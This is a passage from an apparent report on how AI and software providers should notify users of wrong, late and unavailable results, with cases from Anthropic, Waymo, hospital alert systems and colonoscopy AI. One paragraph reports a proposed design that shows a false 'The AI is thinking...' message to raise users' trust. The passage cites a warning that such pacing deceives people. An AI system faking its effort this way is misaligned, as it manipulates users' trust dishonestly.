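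None of this let users identify which answers had come from the wrong server. If the programmer described earlier had 100 Sonnet 4 answers from mid-August, each with a 0.8% chance of having gone to the wrong server, checking them all would take 200 minutes. On average, fewer than one would have been misrouted, and even that one might not be wrong. By the rule above, it made sense for the programmer to do nothing in response to the notice.

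In the worst hour, however, checking would have saved time if every misrouted answer was wrong, because skipping the check lost users 3.2 minutes per answer and doing it took 2. But users did not learn which hour that was until 17 September, and by then most had presumably built on their answers or thrown them away.

If Anthropic had given each user a list of their misrouted requests, the programmer could have checked the one or two answers on their list in a few minutes. Anthropic worked out what share of requests and users the bug had affected, so it may have had the records to make such lists, but it did not offer them in its notices.

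### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Something similar happened with Claude Code the following spring. Three changes made its work worse at various times between 4 March and 20 April 2026, and Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April. Users already knew about the lower default for reasoning, but they waited four weeks for an explanation of the bug that made the model forget its earlier reasoning.

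This explanation was more useful than the notices of 2025. It gave the dates, affected models and symptoms for each change. According to the explanation, Anthropic's developer interface, the API, was unaffected, so companies using Claude that way didn't need to recheck their work. The forgetting bug affected only sessions resumed after a break of more than an hour, so a programmer could look for such sessions between 26 March and 10 April and review the code written in them.

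Anthropic did not suggest such a review. It reset every subscriber's usage limits, which made up for lost allowance but did not fix flawed code already in somebody's product.

Some users were not satisfied. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses to their complaints. One wrote that he appreciated the explanation but did not trust that every issue was resolved. People who complain in public are not a representative sample of users. Still, if a company waits until it is certain before telling users about a problem, it should expect some of them to have drawn their own conclusions by then.

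### Correcting results already used

A medical device that failed in the same period shows that a provider can do more than publish dates. Emano Flow is a smartphone app that uses sound to estimate how much and how fast a patient urinates. Its models were trained on audio recorded at 44,100 samples per second, but from 22 March to 29 May 2026 the app recorded at 48,000. The models would have processed each recording as if it were about 9% longer than it was. An FDA recall entry (2026) describes the results as systematically biased, usually towards overestimating flow and volume.

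Knowing the direction of the error helps because weak flow can be a sign of a blockage. An overestimate could make a patient with a blockage look healthy, so a doctor with limited time should start with patients whose results were just inside the normal range. The word "usually" means that other patients' results might also be misleading.

The company also made corrected results available to care teams. It could presumably do this because it still had the recordings and could process them again at the right rate. Providers have to design for this from the start. If a provider keeps neither its inputs nor a record of who received which result, it can only apologize and say when the affected results were produced.

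When a provider can't recalculate results, it can at least help users work out whether the problem affects them. An unfinished version of GE's electrocardiograph software, which did not involve AI, could attach clinical information to the wrong patient. According to the FDA (2026), letters sent from 21 April included instructions for checking which version a customer had. A hospital with a different version didn't need to check any further.

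Intermittent faults are harder to trace. A separate FDA (2026) entry describes another GE product without AI, in which selecting a patient could open the previous patient's scans with no warning on the screen. A hospital can tell from the version number that it is at risk, but not which reports a doctor wrote while looking at the wrong person's images.

The reliance rule can help users decide how far back to go, if they count only the harm they can still prevent. A climb that ended safely at 14:12 needs no further attention, even if the prediction was wrong, but a flow test from March may still influence whether a patient has surgery in October.

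A correction also has to reach whoever is now responsible for the decision. If the controller approved a climb at 14:15 and has since handed the aircraft to a colleague in the next sector, a notice on the first controller's screen doesn't reach the colleague. The first controller can phone the colleague, but is more likely to remember to if the notice lists the affected aircraft.

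## Telling users that results are late

A late result may be correct, but the user has to decide how long to wait for it and, once it arrives, whether it still applies.

### Late or out of date

Suppose the climb tool usually delivers a prediction in two seconds, but an overloaded server slows it down. At first the controller sees only a blank next to the aircraft, and can't tell whether a number will appear in five seconds, in a minute or never.

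The prediction then arrives 15 seconds late. If the aircraft is still flying level, waiting for permission to climb, the prediction is as good as it would have been on time. Similarly, a programmer who waits four minutes for a piece of code loses that time, but the code is no worse.

The result is different if the aircraft has been climbing throughout the delay. Suppose the tool also shows a second number, the height each aircraft will reach in one minute. Radar measures an aircraft climbing through 29,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute, so the tool forecasts 31,000 feet. Another aircraft is flying level at 32,000 feet, and the controller sees the required gap of 1,000 feet. But the climbing aircraft gained 500 feet during the delay, so a minute after the controller reads the forecast, it will be at 31,500 feet, only 500 feet below the other aircraft.

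This is an accuracy failure in disguise. The model did nothing wrong, and the forecast would have been right if the controller had read it 15 seconds earlier. A monitor that checks the calculation finds no error, and a monitor that counts delivered results finds none missing. The controller is still reading a number that is 500 feet too low. (If the other aircraft had been below the climbing one, the delay would have been harmless, because the real gap would have been wider than the forecast one.)

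The predicted climb rate goes out of date more slowly than the forecast height. A rate of 2,000 feet per minute is probably still about right 15 seconds later, unless the pilot has levelled off. Designers therefore need to ask how quickly each output goes out of date, even when one tool produces them all.

### The time of the data

A timestamp can mislead users if it doesn't show when the data was collected. Many pilots in the United States can see storms on a cockpit display that combines images from NEXRAD, a network of weather radars on the ground. The display shows the age of the combined image. In 2012, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) warned pilots that this age could mislead them because it was counted from when the system assembled the image, not from when the radars observed the weather (HeliHub, *NTSB Issues Safety Alert on Limitations of In-Cockpit Weather Radar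 Displays*, 2012).

AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes one of the two fatal accidents the NTSB cited, in which an aircraft broke up in a developing rain shower, killing the pilot and four passengers. The last three weather pictures the pilot received probably each showed an age of one minute, but the weather in them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. A storm moving at 30 miles per hour travels four miles in eight minutes, and a growing storm may have looked much weaker when the radars last observed it.

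Pilots' handbooks now explain the delay in NEXRAD radar images, and Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* says that probably every current pilot knows about it. Yet the article also reports 13 accidents in the NTSB's database connected with NEXRAD. The delay may not have caused all of them, but pilots who know that every image is somewhat old still have to guess how old a particular image is.

Each result should carry the time of the data it uses. The time of display is also useful, because the difference between the two shows how much delay the system adds. If every new forecast uses data that are 40 seconds old, the system is slow. If new forecasts keep appearing but the time of their data stops advancing, a feed has probably stopped. Recording both times also lets investigators work out what the controller could see when making a decision.

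A result that combines several inputs has no single age. The climb tool might use a radar height from three seconds ago and a temperature from 20 minutes ago. If the screen shows only the newer time, the controller may not notice that the temperature sensor has failed. If it shows only the older time, every forecast looks 20 minutes out of date. A better design would give each input its own age limit, perhaps an hour for temperature and a few seconds for height, and alert the controller when any input exceeds it.

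### How old is too old

For a quantity that changes steadily, the limit is a simple division:

$$\text{longest acceptable age} = \frac{\text{error the user can tolerate}}{\text{speed at which the situation changes}}$$

An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute gains about 33 feet per second. If controllers need a gap of 1,000 feet and plan for 1,500, they have 500 feet to spare. The aircraft climbs that far in 15 seconds, so the software should remove the forecast height by the time its data are 15 seconds old.

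It should mark the forecast as old before removing it at 15 seconds. If the forecast can be wrong by 200 feet even with fresh data, a six-second delay adds another 200 feet of possible error. The forecast could therefore appear normally for six seconds, then carry a mark until it disappears. A more cautious designer would first subtract the ordinary error from the spare 500 feet, leaving 300 feet for the delay and a limit of nine seconds.

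The limit also has to be practical. If radar measures each aircraft's height only every ten seconds, a nine-second limit makes every forecast vanish just before its replacement arrives. Controllers would soon learn to ignore the blanks. The designer would have to get more frequent data, or ask controllers to plan for wider gaps.

An aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute uses up the same margin twice as fast as one climbing at 2,000, so the software should calculate the delay limit for each aircraft or use the limit for the fastest-climbing aircraft for all of them. The formula gives no limit for an aircraft in level flight, but its pilot may start to climb at any moment, so the designer also needs to set a fixed maximum.

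If the age of the data is available, software can often correct the forecast instead of removing it. In the example, it could add the missing 500 feet. This works if the aircraft has kept climbing at the same rate, which becomes less certain with every second of delay.

The count has to start when the radar takes its measurement and continue while the number is on the screen. A forecast that was 5 seconds old when it appeared is 15 seconds old 10 seconds later. If the controller's workstation keeps the count, it can remove old numbers even after losing its connection to the server.

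### What people read into a delay

People also treat a delay as evidence about the quality of a result. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In most of the studies, participants read how quickly an algorithm or a human colleague had made a prediction, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause". They judged slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate than fast ones and were less willing to use them. When the predictions came from humans, participants preferred the slow ones.

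In a study about sales forecasts, slowness affected accuracy ratings much less for an algorithm than for a human forecaster. It lowered the algorithm's rating from 4.91 to 4.69 on a seven-point scale and raised the human's from 3.34 to 4.85. The effect on algorithms' ratings may grow with use. When people rated 12 football predictions in a row, the gap between the fast and slow algorithms was 0.44 points on the first prediction and 0.78 on the last.

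Response time also affected decisions about small amounts of money. In the last study, participants chose three predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. They picked fast predictions 63.5% of the time, even though the researchers had assigned response times at random, so speed was unrelated to accuracy.

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. Their participants made simple visual judgements with advice from an algorithm. When the advice took longer to arrive, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less.

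Both results can be true, because Efendić's participants mostly read about a delay, while Park's sat through one. In interviews, Park's participants said they used the time to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's, which could help someone tell good advice from bad. Reading that an algorithm is slow doesn't give people time to think, and it hints that something may be wrong with the algorithm.

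The apparent difficulty of the task may matter too. About 79% of the people Efendić and colleagues asked thought that forecasting sales was easy for an algorithm, so there was no obvious reason for a long pause. In two further studies, people judged slow predictions to be more accurate than fast ones when the predictions were described as very difficult. Park's visual task may have seemed hard for a machine. However, the result about difficulty comes from only 200 people and combines ratings of humans and algorithms, and nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

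A long wait for a language model's answer can be a sign of extra work, because some models spend more time reasoning before they answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how people interpret a wait that involves no extra work. They gave 240 people the same model, GPT-4o, and delayed the first word of each answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did, at about 6.1 versus 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Trust in the information did not differ significantly between the groups.

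Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Others suspected a technical problem, especially after the longest waits, and one wondered whether the internet connection had failed. Both explanations were wrong because the delay was deliberate.

People seem to give slow answers less credit in everyday use. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They used days when congestion slowed a particular model to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the answer. Slower answers did not detectably win more votes. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1%, and most of the drop was in the slowest fifth of conversations.

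The two studies measured different delays. Tan's participants waited longer for the first word, while Chen and colleagues measured the time to the last word of answers that visitors could mostly watch as they appeared. Neither study tested whether waiting made people more likely to accept wrong answers, which is what designers of failure notices would most like to know.

### Giving the reason for the delay

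An air traffic controller who gets a late prediction may think the tool is faulty or needed more time for a difficult case. Both conclusions are wrong if the server was just busy. If a notice gives the reason for the delay, the controller doesn't have to guess.

| Reason | Possible notice | What the controller can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Load | "Tool busy: predictions taking about 20 seconds" | The prediction should be as good as usual if the data are still recent enough |
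| Fault | "Weather feed not responding: trying again until 14:06" | The prediction may never arrive, so it is time to prepare another method |
| Deliberate computation | "Unusual aircraft type: extra calculation, 10 seconds left" | The delay is normal, and the extra work may or may not improve the prediction |

Sometimes the software can't identify the cause of a delay. The message "No prediction after 20 seconds, cause unknown" is still better than a spinning icon, because it discourages the controller from assuming that the system is working normally.

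Some designs deliberately give a false reason for a delay. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposed displaying "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds to people who trusted an AI assistant too little, so that they wouldn't reject its advice too quickly. The AI did no additional reasoning during that time. This could work, since participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) took a chatbot's displayed thinking time as a sign of effort, which affected their trust and their intention to follow its suggestions. But if the same message appeared because a server was overloaded, people would trust an ordinary answer more just because it was late. Tan and colleagues warn that such pacing can deceive people, and recommend telling users when designers have chosen the timing to influence them.

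A less deceptive approach is to make the wait more pleasant. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that delays beyond four seconds were harder to bear for people talking to a virtual character. Natural conversational fillers, like those people use while thinking, reduced some of the harm to the experience, but artificial wait indicators had no significant effect. Fillers are useful in conversation, but they don't help an air traffic controller with two aircraft converging, who needs to know whether to keep waiting.

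### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's driverless taxis responded. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that they are making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

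Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour also told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars coped with the early stages of the power cut and that the delays grew as it continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But the city's emergency director remembered problems starting almost immediately.

Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes among the just over 800 cars that entered the affected area. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times and that Waymo's cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

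By Waymo's account, the trouble was lateness rather than bad driving decisions. A queue can produce long delays from a fairly small overload. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and receives 24. After ten minutes, 40 requests are waiting and a new one takes two minutes to reach the front. After half an hour, it takes six. (These figures are invented.)

Whether a late answer was still useful depended on the question. If a car's query was whether the traffic lights were dark, an answer six minutes later was probably still correct. If the query was whether the junction was clear, the answer was out of date within seconds.

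Waiting is a sensible default when a single car can't determine whether to proceed at a junction, but it works poorly when hundreds of cars do it on the same evening. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need confirmation from remote staff. This shortens the delay by removing a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, and it helps only if the cars are right to proceed.

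People outside the cars most needed a notice. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. A warning that too few staff were available to handle requests, and that cars might therefore block junctions for several minutes, could have helped dispatchers send ambulances another way. At the hearing, Waymo said its delay in setting up clear, proactive communication with the city was unacceptable.

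### Waiting, showing part of the result or giving up

A user can wait for a late result only as long as there is still time to do the job another way:

$$\text{longest wait} = \text{time left to act} - \text{time the fallback takes}$$

In the earlier example, the controller had 90 seconds to act on a slow climb. If measuring the climb on radar instead takes 60 seconds, the controller can wait at most 30 seconds for the tool. Software that spends 40 seconds retrying a dead temperature sensor leaves too little time for the radar measurement. Engineers should base the tool's timeout (the point at which it stops waiting) on the controller's deadline and fit any retries within it.

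The tool could start the fallback early by measuring each aircraft's climb as soon as a prediction is late, so that the measurement is partly or completely ready when the timeout arrives. This uses some computing power, but the controller loses much less time.

A long wait is also a sign that the result may never arrive. Suppose 95 of every 100 predictions arrive within five seconds, three take up to a minute and two never arrive. At first, the chance that a controller will never get a prediction is 2%. If it hasn't arrived after five seconds, the chance rises to 40%. Designers can measure these odds for their own system and use them to decide when to replace a blank space with a notice.

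A partial or rough result can be better than waiting or giving up. An overloaded climb tool could predict climbs for converging aircraft first and leave the others blank. It could also show a quick estimate from the older performance table, as long as the controller can see that the estimate is rougher and requires a wider gap between aircraft.

A partial result is dangerous when it looks complete. Half of a list of possible drug interactions may look like the whole list, and a doctor who stops there could miss the one that matters. The display should show whether more results are coming or the rest have failed.

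Users can also judge a substitute answer more harshly when it arrives very quickly. The site compar:IA sometimes replaced a fresh answer with a stored one from the same model, which filled the screen in a fraction of a second. Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had received votes both when visitors watched the model write them and when they appeared almost at once. Excluding ties, the texts won 57% of their votes in the first case and 29% in the second. Visitors also called the instant version incorrect more often. They were choosing between two answers rather than acting on one, but a provider that uses stored answers under load should not assume that users will judge them on their content.

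The software also has to deal with a result that arrives after the timeout. Suppose the controller has given up on the tool, measured the climb on radar and stopped the aircraft at 32,000 feet. Ten seconds later, the missing forecast appears and shows the aircraft climbing through 33,000. The software should discard it and calculate a new one that takes the controller's instruction into account.

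## Telling users that the system is unavailable

When the climb tool stops working, the controller sees blanks where the predictions should be. Some other systems display something only when they detect a problem, so if one of them stops working, its users see the same thing they see when there is no problem.

### Silence mistaken for an all-clear

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had software that reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces how the reminder failed. In November 2009 somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 without updating the reminder to match. Doctors still got reminders for patients already on the drug, who kept the old code, but not for new patients. Because the reminder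 was due only after a year on the drug, nothing visibly changed for the first year, and then the reminders dwindled.

Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when he demonstrated the reminder on some test patients and it did not appear. The hospital fixed the fault the next day. By then the reminder had failed to appear an estimated 9,774 times, though many of those would have been for the same patients. The reminder was a fixed rule, but a learned model that flags suspicious scans could also stop flagging them without anyone noticing.

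Users at the same hospital reported the opposite fault at once. After a software upgrade, reminders appeared for the wrong patients, including a suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram. A missing reminder gives nobody anything to complain about. Yet when Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 hospital executives in charge of clinical software, 24 had learned of faults from users and only 6 from reviewing reports of how the software performed. (The sample was small and not representative.)

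The usual remedy is a visible sign that the system is running. The software can send the display a signal every second, which engineers call a heartbeat. If three signals in a row fail to arrive, the display replaces its green light with "Not checking". A green light that the software only turns on at start-up is not enough, because it stays on after a crash.

A heartbeat would not have helped with amiodarone, because the reminder software was still running and only one rule had failed, for some patients. A line such as "Thyroid test: last done in March" would have been better, since a doctor might notice if it was missing. But the hospital had 201 active alerts, and nobody would read a line for each one. For most alerts, it makes more sense to enter a made-up patient every day who should set off the alert, and have engineers investigate if it doesn't go off. The patient has to be new each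 time, because one entered before November 2009 would have carried the old drug code and set off the reminder as usual.

Silence also becomes more suspicious the longer it lasts. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per day, the chance of seeing none for *t* days is

$$P(\text{silence}) = e^{-rt}$$

which falls below 1% when *t* reaches about 4.6/*r*. Another of the hospital's reminders, for lead tests in two-year-olds, stopped for 850 days after somebody accidentally added conditions about gender and smoking to the rule. It should have appeared about 208 times a day, so half an hour of silence during a working day would have been enough to raise suspicion. For an alert that normally appears once a month, the same calculation gives 4.6 months, and only a test will reveal the fault in reasonable time.

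An outage can also look like a valid result. The hospital's reminder software relied on a separate service to list the drugs in each class. After a restart, a database fault made that service return an empty list for antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin. The reminder software then treated every patient as taking none of them, and over 19 days it made about 70,000 unnecessary suggestions to prescribe them. This fault produced visible errors, but in a drug-interaction checker the same empty list could have produced a false all-clear. Designers need to keep "nothing found" separate from "not checked" at every step, including on the screen.

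### What the notice should contain

Once the system or its engineers know about an outage, the climb tool's notice could read:

> Climb predictions have been unavailable on all screens since 14:05. Radar heights and conflict alerts are working. Use measured climb rates (press F4) and leave wider gaps between aircraft. We don't know when predictions will return. The next update is at 14:20. The shift supervisor can answer questions.

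The controller needs to know what still works as well as what doesn't. Without the second sentence, a cautious controller might stop trusting the conflict alerts too, and a less cautious one might assume they were working even when they weren't. The words "on all screens" also save the controller from trying another workstation.

EASA includes a workaround with clear instructions in HF-32, and the instructions have to remain available during the outage. If a hospital keeps its paper-chart procedure only on the server that fails, staff can't read it when they need it. Similarly, users who can't sign in can't see a support number that appears only after sign-in. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to write standard procedures for incidents involving AI and to train staff in what to do when its output is invalid. If people have already practised a procedure, the notice only has to name it.

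Users also need to know whom to ask, and that person should be able to answer in time. For a controller, that is the supervisor in the room, not the software company.

If the provider doesn't know when service will return, it should say so and say when it will post the next update, even if it may have nothing new to report by then. Users can then do other work instead of refreshing the page. An optimistic guess is worse than no estimate, because people who expect the tool back in ten minutes keep putting off switching to the fallback.

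A user can make a reasonable decision without an estimate. Suppose a programmer's AI tool is down and setting up another would take 15 minutes. For an outage shorter than 15 minutes it is better to wait, and for a longer one it is better to switch at once. A programmer who doesn't know the length can wait 15 minutes and then switch. If the outage turns out to be short, this loses no more time than necessary. If it is long, it loses 30 minutes, twice what somebody with perfect foresight would have lost, and it can never do worse than that. (This assumes that the other tool is just as good.)

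Even when engineers can't predict when an outage will end, they can often give the earliest time the system could return. If they know at 14:00 that the repair will take at least an hour, "not before 15:00" is enough information for a programmer to decide to switch to a fallback now. An air traffic controller with two converging aircraft should use the fallback immediately, whatever the notice says.

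### One long outage or many short ones

Providers often describe reliability as availability, the share of time in which a service works. The outage it allows is

$$\text{outage allowed} = (1 - \text{availability}) \times \text{length of the period}$$

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so 99.5% availability allows 3.6 hours of outage and 99.9% allows 43 minutes. A service usually depends on several parts. If the climb tool needs a weather feed, a server and a network, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, the tool is available 99.7% of the time, which allows 2.2 hours of outage a month.

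The percentage doesn't show how the downtime is spread out. The 3.6 hours could be a single outage or 43 outages of five minutes each. The chance that the tool goes down during any particular three-minute climb is about 1 in 14,400 with one outage a month and about 1 in 335 with 43.

The main problem in a long outage is that controllers have to keep working without the system, so managers may have to send fewer aircraft into the sector and bring in more staff. Controllers also need continued updates, and one who starts a shift two hours into the outage needs the whole notice, not just the latest change.

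In a five-minute outage, nobody has time to write a notice, so the software has to display and remove it automatically. A fallback that takes ten minutes to set up is useless because the tool will be back first, so the measured climb rates should already be on the screen or one keypress away. If the tool keeps failing and recovering, the controller may be better off with a single notice that the tool is unavailable, which stays up until the tool has worked for, say, 20 minutes without a break.

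The same service can have both kinds of outage. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on August 24, 2026* (2026), from a company that sells outage monitoring, lists a failure of Anthropic's Claude from 05:07 to 08:31 UTC. If every request failed throughout, those 204 minutes used up nearly all of the 216 minutes of downtime that 99.5% availability allows in a 30-day month. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on October 24, 2026* (2026) lists a six-minute outage, from 00:32 to 00:38. A service could have seven outages of that length in a month and still reach 99.9%.

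Often only some requests fail. If one request in five fails for an hour, a provider could count 60 minutes of outage, 12, or none, depending on how it defines an outage. Anyone comparing two providers' availability percentages should check which definition each uses.

A good fallback reduces the time users spend without a working system. If the tool is unavailable 0.5% of the time, the fallback is unavailable 1% of the time, and they fail independently, both will be unavailable at once for about two minutes a month. Their failures won't be independent if they share a network.

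Users of a highly available system get little practice working without it. At 99.9% availability, a controller on duty for 150 hours a month works without predictions for about nine minutes.

### Can users still do the work?

Fallback instructions are useful only if users can still carry them out. The best-known evidence that they might not be able to comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The system was active only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction.

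The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the whole drop, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in 17 patients examined without AI after its introduction that they would have found before.

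But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

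Some of their other figures are also reasons for caution. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less than before they had it. The loss of skill may have been larger than the help from the AI, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as would happen if luck had raised those starting rates. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination, about 0.06, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

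A larger trial in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. Both studies were long enough that doctors may have improved with experience, which could hide a loss of skill.

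The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish ones still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. That would help a hospital that gives up its AI, but not one whose AI fails suddenly, because its doctors would still be used to having help. The Polish study is therefore closer to an outage, although its doctors were not taken by surprise.

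*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence that people keep their skills is also thin, so it would be premature to tell managers that their staff have lost their skills or that they haven't. Managers can find out by measuring how well people work with the tool switched off. Regular practice is the obvious precaution, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so if their loss of skill was real, frequent practice did not prevent it. Until managers have measurements, it is safer for controllers to leave wider gaps during an outage than they did before they had the tool.

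### Claude's outage of 29 September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude had an outage that affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork, the chat service and the API. Anthropic described the outage in *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), a page of updates for users. The table compares these updates with Anthropic's later account of what happened.

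| Time (UTC) | State of the service | What Anthropic posted |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Errors begin | Nothing |
| 14:21 | Requests fail and conversations don't load | A list of these symptoms, with advice that retrying may work |
| 14:28 to 14:30 | Errors continue | The API and developer console are affected too |
| 14:36 | The first fault eases | Nothing |
| 14:41 | A second fault affects sign-in and new sessions | Errors have dropped, but some sign-ins and sessions still fail |
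| 14:59 | Most services recover | Nothing |
| 15:00 | Mostly working | A full list of lost functions, a request not to sign out, and a promise of an update within 30 minutes |
| 15:11 | Mostly working | Most services recovered at 14:59, but some messages sent since 14:00 may be lost |

For the first 21 minutes, users had no information except error messages. Schenck (2026), in *Is Claude down for you?*, writes that users usually wonder whether their internet connection or device is at fault. People whose software used Claude automatically might not have seen even an error. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) describes operators who learn of such failures when a customer complains, or when they find many failed runs hours later. NoCrash is selling a product to those operators, but the description is plausible.

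The 15:00 post was by far the best of the six. It separated what worked (mostly existing conversations) from what didn't, and gave a time for the next update. But Anthropic published it one minute after most of the listed functions had come back. For the next 11 minutes, anyone who believed it would have avoided services that were working. That wasted a little time, but telling users that a broken service was working would have been far worse.

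The request not to sign out would have been more useful earlier. Signing out and back in is one of the first things people try when an app isn't working, and anyone who did so during the second fault risked locking themselves out. Anthropic may not have understood the sign-in problem before 15:00, but by 14:41 it knew that some sign-ins were failing.

The warning about lost messages came 71 minutes after the first messages could have disappeared. Engineers presumably had to investigate before they could confirm the loss, but "Keep a copy of anything important" would have been sound advice at 14:21 whatever the cause. The posts suggested no way to get work done other than retrying.

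The right information also has to reach users. Those who subscribed to the incident by email got every update, but those who chose text messages got one only when Anthropic opened or resolved an incident, so they would not have received the advice to stay signed in by text. News reports can also be out of date. TMTPost's *Claude.ai、Claude Code等服务出现故障，Anthropic正在调查*, a Chinese report published at 14:32, said the API was running normally, although Anthropic had posted about API errors four minutes earlier.

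Anthropic had done better a week before at telling users which models were working. On 22 September, when several of its models were returning errors, its *Claude Status* page listed at 01:35 UTC which had recovered (Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5 and 5.1) and which had not (Opus 5). A programmer stuck on Opus 5 could switch to Fable straight away. But the earlier posts had mentioned only the 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos, so people using Fable 5 weren't told it was affected until it was working again.

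### Returning to service

According to NoCrash, Anthropic marked the September incident as resolved at 16:27, almost an hour and a half after most services had recovered. The company monitored for further problems in the meantime. Users also have tasks to do before they resume normal use.

After an outage, users first have to find out what they missed, because a repaired system does not necessarily catch up by itself. The hospital's lead-test reminder applied only to children aged 23 to 29 months, and it was broken for about 28 months. Many children therefore passed through the whole age range without triggering it. The repair did not help them, though the reminder for three-year-olds may have caught some later. To find the rest, somebody would have to search the records for two-year-olds without a test. The notice that service has returned should give the start and end of the outage so that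 users know which records to search.

If Claude finished a task but the reply never arrived, retrying the task could, for example, send a customer the same email twice. A list of which requests finished would prevent this.

Work also piles up during an outage. If it arrives at a steady rate, the time needed to clear the backlog is

$$\text{time to clear} = \text{length of outage} \times \frac{\text{arrival rate}}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrival rate}}$$

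Suppose a hospital's AI can read 30 scans an hour and receives 24. After a three-hour outage, 72 scans are waiting, and the backlog shrinks by only 6 an hour, so the delay lasts another 12 hours. A doctor who is told only that the AI is "back" may expect a result within minutes. The notice should include the current delay, and staff should move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

The restored system may also be missing information. If nurses recorded new prescriptions on paper while a drug-interaction checker was down, the message "No interactions found" covers only the older prescriptions until somebody enters the new ones. The checker should mark its results as incomplete until staff confirm that they have entered all the new prescriptions.

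After an outage, users have to decide when to rely fully on the system again. Controllers using the climb tool can detect a large fault within minutes by checking its predictions against radar. A tool that meets its specification gets 95% of predictions within 200 feet per minute, so it is about 25 times as likely to get five in a row right as a tool that misses half the time. But it is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as a tool that misses 10% of the time. Controllers can't detect a small remaining fault by watching a few aircraft, so the engineers should test the tool on recorded traffic before returning it to service.

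Meanwhile, the controller can keep the measured climb rates next to the predictions and finish any climb already under way with the method used to plan it. Changing methods partway through would mean recalculating the gap between two aircraft while they are already converging.

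## Wording and displaying the notice

An air traffic controller may have two seconds to read a failure notice while talking to a pilot. Whether the controller takes in the facts depends on how the notice attracts attention, which fact comes first and what else is on the screen.

### Warning, caution and advisory

Aircraft makers already have rules for how prominent an alert should be. CS 25.1322, published with its official guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, divides flight crew alerts into three levels. The matching American rule, reproduced in FAA (2022), uses the same hierarchy.

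| Level | When the crew must notice | When the crew must respond | Colour |
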